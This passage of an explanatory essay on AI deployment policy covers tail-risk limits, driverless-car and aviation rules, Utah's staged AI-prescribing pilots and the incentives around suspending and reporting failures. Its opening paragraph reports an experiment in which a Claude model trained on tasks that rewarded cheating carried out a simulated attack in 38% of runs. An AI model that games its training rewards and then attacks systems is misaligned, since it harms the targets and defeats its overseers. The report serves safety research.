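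An experiment by Anthropic gives Bengio's explanation some support. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models they tested never did. Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to this kind of attack, but finding out whether it did so at OpenAI would require similar experiments on OpenAI's models and training.

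## When a failure should stop or limit deployment

An investigation can take months, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether the system keeps running. A rule for that decision can combine all three standards. It seeks the least harm on average, but rejects any option that exceeds a limit on the tail or on a particular behaviour:

minimise E[H], subject to T(H) ≤ L and rₖ ≤ ℓₖ for every listed behaviour k

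H is the harm done in a year, and E[H] is its mean. T(H) is a measure of the tail of H, and L is the highest value allowed for T(H). The rate of behaviour k, such as passing a stopped school bus, is rₖ, and the limit on that rate is ℓₖ.

The options include having people do the work and restricting the system, such as by keeping a car off freeways. Sometimes no option qualifies, so whoever writes the rule has to specify a fallback. For example, Austin's human drivers would also exceed a limit of zero on passing school buses.

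### A limit on the worst years

Conditional value at risk, a common measure of the tail, is the mean of a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Bank regulators call it expected shortfall and use it to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. The worst 5% of System B's years are the 1% with the fault and 4% that are ordinary, so their mean is (1 × 90,100 + 4 × 100)/5, or 18,100 harms.

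| Harms per year | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Level not exceeded in 95% of years | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of years | 2,000 | 1,000 | 18,100 |

A regulator who capped the last figure at the human level of 2,000 would exclude System B, even though its mean equals System A's. If the regulator capped the 95% level instead, System B would look the safest of the three, because that level doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of years are.

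The result hardly depends on the choice of 5%. If q is the share of worst cases considered, System B's conditional value at risk is 100 + 900/q for any q of at least 1%, and it stays above 2,000 until q reaches about 47%.

System B could also qualify if its operators could stop it quickly. It would meet the 5% limit if the fault added no more than 9,500 harms, which would take about 38 days at 247 harms a day. If the operators could reliably stop it within a week, the mean of its worst 5% of years would fall to about 450 harms, less than half of System A's.

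A tail limit can increase average harm. Suppose another system had System B's ordinary years, but its fault added 40,000 harms instead of 90,000. It would average 500 harms a year, half of System A's average, but 8,100 in its worst 5% of years. Applying the limit would mean choosing System A instead, with 500 more harms in an average year. Even the cautious chooser with r(p) = p² in Buchak's theory would accept this system, valuing it at 896 harms against System A's 1,000. A regulator who sets the limit at the human level is therefore more cautious than that chooser.

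A regulator also cannot estimate the tail risk from the record alone. Nine times in ten, System B would go ten years without a fault, and the worst years in that record would average 100 harms. The estimate has to come partly from an analysis of what could go wrong and how quickly someone could stop it.

### What existing rules test

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) judged automated cars mainly by their average outcomes. It said governments should license them only if they promise less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If the cars meet that condition, the commission held, unavoidable risks are no reason to keep them off the road.

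Other rules from the commission limit this use of averages. One addresses rare, severe outcomes by treating automated driving as justifiable only if conceivable attacks on the cars' computers could not do enough harm to permanently destroy public confidence in road transport. Another forbids a car in an unavoidable crash from choosing victims by age or sex, or offsetting one victim against another. That ban covers the car's behavior in an emergency, so it does not prevent a regulator from comparing total deaths before licensing.

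Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at improving road safety overall. Suppose the average driver has one injury crash per million miles and a careful, competent one has 0.5. A car with 0.7 would have a positive risk balance but fall short of the British standard. Cars must also have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, but the Act gives no number for this per-behaviour limit.

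American law requires a vehicle recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, however safe the manufacturer's vehicles are on average. A manufacturer that finds such a defect has five working days to notify the regulator and must offer a free remedy. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures, which need not be large, can establish a defect. Recalled vehicles usually stay on the road. Waymo's taxis, for example, kept running on city streets after its recall over closed freeway lanes.

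Aviation has the most explicit limits on rare failures. American and European guidance sets a maximum probability for each way a large airliner's systems can fail, depending on how severe the failure would be.

| Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
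| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, so each could occur no more than once in a billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

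Nobody can test software for three billion hours, so aviation engineers do not normally assign a probability to software errors. Instead, they follow a stricter development process when a failure would be more severe, and trace each piece of code to a written requirement. This tracing is hard for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report each serious incident, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, but a report does not automatically suspend the system.

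These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, they would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate vehicle law.

### Deploying before the evidence is complete

A regulator will rarely have enough evidence before launch to show that a system passes any of these tests. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that only large-scale driving can show that a car is safe enough, so a developer who requires that proof before deployment can never deploy.

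In their example, a developer drives 10 million test miles without incident and runs 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of recorded driving. A hazard that arises once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing, and a car will meet one of those 18 every 5.4 million miles. If one encounter in ten is fatal, the cars will kill someone every 54 million miles, about 1.7 times as often as American drivers did in 2013.

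Koopman and Wagner propose accepting less certainty at launch in return for stricter obligations afterwards, an approach they call positive trust balance. The developer must expect the car to be safe enough, based on sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable. After launch, it must monitor the cars for near misses as well as crashes, and correct the causes without waiting for deaths. It also needs a safety culture that makes this commitment credible. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a poor system can be launched because later updates will fix it.

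When a developer is unsure whether its system is safe, feedback from a pilot can limit the harm. Suppose a developer thinks its cars have a 90% chance of causing 0.2 injury crashes per million miles and a 10% chance of causing 2, while human drivers cause 1. The expected rate is 0.38, so the cars look safer than people on average, despite the 10% chance that they are twice as dangerous. The developer runs a pilot of 5 million miles and will stop at the fifth injury crash. The dangerous version would reach five crashes during the pilot 97% of the time, and the safe version 0.4% of the time. The dangerous cars would typically stop after about 2.5 million miles, having caused two or three more injury crashes than people would have. Without feedback, they would cause 100 more than people over 100 million miles.

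This works only if the developer counts failures honestly and stops deployment when the rule requires it. A regulator cannot verify a safety culture as easily as a crash rate, but it can check how the developer handled earlier faults. It can also write the stopping rule into the permit, so that it relies less on trusting the developer.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

Utah has begun to use staged permits of this kind in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that a company can test an AI service. In a pilot that runs until October 2027, an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan, then prescribes creams and gels. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

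1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a physician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) calls the last sample weekly, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also calls it monthly, with a minimum of 10%.

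To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also not miss any "hard stops", rules that block or refer patients such as minors and pregnant women. The pilot therefore uses all three standards, with agreement as a rough measure of average quality.

The next table shows how likely the reviews are to include at least one failure, if each patient receives one prescription.

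| True failure rate | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The early stages would catch a common fault but would probably miss one that affects 1 prescription in 1,000. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 prescriptions without a failure, and as high as 0.6% after 500. Even these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every failure they see.

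Sampling is slower still. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is wrong, a 10% sample will take ten months on average to include a wrong one. At 10,000 a month and the same error rate, it will take about one month, but the sample will still catch only about one failure in ten. Patients' complaints and reports of side effects may reveal the others sooner.

The 95% requirement is also an imprecise test when applied to 100 cases. If physicians would agree with an AI 90% of the time in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of passing. If they would agree exactly 95% of the time, it has a 38% chance of failing. Disagreements also vary in importance, from a physician preferring a different cream to one noticing that the patient should not have been treated at all.

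Hard stops address the more serious kind of failure, but they apply to few patients. If 2% of applicants are pregnant or breastfeeding, 500 patients will include about ten. Even if the AI correctly stops all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients overall. The company could test the rule much more thoroughly with several hundred invented patients, although this would not show how often real patients answer the question wrongly.

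These weaknesses are tolerable for acne because the pilot directly limits how severe a failure can be. The AI may not treat severe acne or prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The state's policy is to demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, is a harder test of that policy. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the pilot covers about 190 medicines. The list in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes blood thinners, and a wrong decision about those can cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

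Under that agreement, physicians would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly across the medicines, there would be fewer than two for each. The state has since changed the requirement to 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list. The new requirement is clearly better, but a group could have 250 renewals without a failure and still have a failure rate of 1.2%.

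Nonalgorithmic also reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, so at most two groups can have reached 250 by then. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. But with fewer than 600 renewals, the true rate of adverse events could still be 0.5% or slightly more. It could be higher if some events went unnoticed, since the agreement requires the company to report only the harms it becomes aware of.

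State approval also doesn't settle whether federal rules apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What a suspension costs

Suspending a system usually sends its users back to the human alternative, which has its own risks. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, and the people who would otherwise drive have 1. If a pause shifts 10 million miles to those drivers, about two and a half weeks of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026, expected injury crashes rise from 2 to 10. The pause reduces harm only if it removes a hazard worse than those eight additional crashes.

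Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, and f the number of injury crashes it would add per million miles. The pause reduces expected injury crashes if p × f is greater than 0.8. If the fault is certainly real, the pause therefore reduces expected crashes only if the fault makes the cars more than five times as dangerous as usual. If the fault has a one-in-four chance of being real, it must add more than 3.2 injury crashes per million miles.

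Fewer crashes can justify a pause if they are severe or if some passengers skip their trips instead of driving. If a regulator counts a death as equal to 50 injury crashes, a fault expected to cause 0.16 deaths over the 10 million miles is enough to justify a pause. If a third of the trips don't happen, people will have 6.7 injury crashes instead of 10, and the pause will add 4.7 instead of eight. Someone who believes in per-behaviour limits may suspend the cars even when doing so is expected to cause more harm than it prevents, but should know how many injuries that decision is likely to cause.

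In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

Refusing to suspend was reasonable at that stage. A suspension would have prevented only the errors that got past both the AI and the physician, and some patients might have gone without their medicine. But that would not justify moving to the next stage, in which physicians review renewals only after the AI has issued them. The board's concerns were more relevant to that next stage, and the state kept the power to block the move.

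### Restricting one domain

Full suspension and unchanged operation are rarely the only choices. Suppose a fault affects only 1 million of the fleet's 10 million miles but causes six additional injury crashes in those miles.

| Expected injury crashes | 9 million unaffected miles | 1 million affected miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the cars running | 1.8 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Suspend the whole fleet | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
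| Keep the cars out of the affected area | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Someone who compared only the first two options would keep all the cars running and accept 5.2 more injury crashes than necessary. The restriction does better because it uses the safer driver for each kind of mile. When the miles can be separated this way, choosing the safer driver for each kind never causes more expected harm than choosing one driver for all of them.

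Regulators have long had the option to stop or limit deployment. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018) cites 2016 guidance from Pennsylvania's transport department on temporarily restricting tests on certain routes after a safety concern.

A limit on deployment must not depend on the ability that failed. A car that cannot recognise a construction zone cannot be relied on to avoid one, which is a good reason to bar such cars from freeways altogether, as California did. A car that does not reliably stop for school buses can still stay off certain streets at certain hours, because that does not require it to recognise a bus. A restriction may move the risk elsewhere, for example if cars barred from freeways take longer routes past more pedestrians.

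Just after a failure, investigators may not know which conditions to restrict, so a short pause of the whole fleet can be justified. Three days at Waymo's early-2026 pace is about 1.6 million miles, so in this example the pause would lead to about 1.3 additional injury crashes. Once replays have shown which conditions trigger the fault, the regulator can let the cars return in all other conditions. A full suspension should last longer if the fault could appear anywhere, if the harm could spread or prevent people from intervening, or if the company's account is unreliable, as Cruise's was.

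The regulator should also specify what evidence will end a suspension. Requiring a record of safe driving under the banned conditions would make the suspension permanent, because suspended cars cannot build that record. Replays, tests on closed roads and trips with a safety driver can provide the evidence instead.

### Suspension and the incentive to report

Under Utah's rules, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause in autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. An automatic rule is quick and does not depend on a regulator's willingness to act, but it also gives a company a reason not to report.

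Suppose reporting a failure would lead to a suspension that costs a company $10 million, and a concealed failure has a 10% chance of being discovered. If discovery brings the same suspension plus a fine, concealment costs less on average unless the fine exceeds $90 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the fine only has to exceed $10 million. School-bus cameras in Austin and independent audits in Utah reveal failures directly, and by making discovery more likely, they also give companies a stronger incentive to report.

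Regulators can also limit what a company loses by reporting a failure honestly. Utah's automatic pause does this to some extent, because the company can keep serving patients as long as it pays physicians to review the prescriptions. Regulators could go further by limiting the pause to the drug or patient group involved when a company reports promptly, and fully suspending only companies that conceal failures.

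The requirement of zero serious adverse events gives companies a reason to avoid finding out about harm or to classify a serious event as minor, so someone outside the company should classify the events. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to physicians. But a company that charges $4 for a renewal has to pay for the physician's time, so regulators should check whether referrals fall as the service grows.

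Finally, an automatic pause after every severe event can suit a small pilot but become unworkable as use grows. If a good system causes one severe event in 10,000 uses, a pause is unlikely during 500 uses, but at 100,000 uses a month there would be about ten. Some patients will also have a heart attack soon after a correct renewal, which could trigger more pauses. At that scale, regulators could investigate every severe event but suspend the system only if the rate is higher than expected or an investigation finds a fault that could harm many others.
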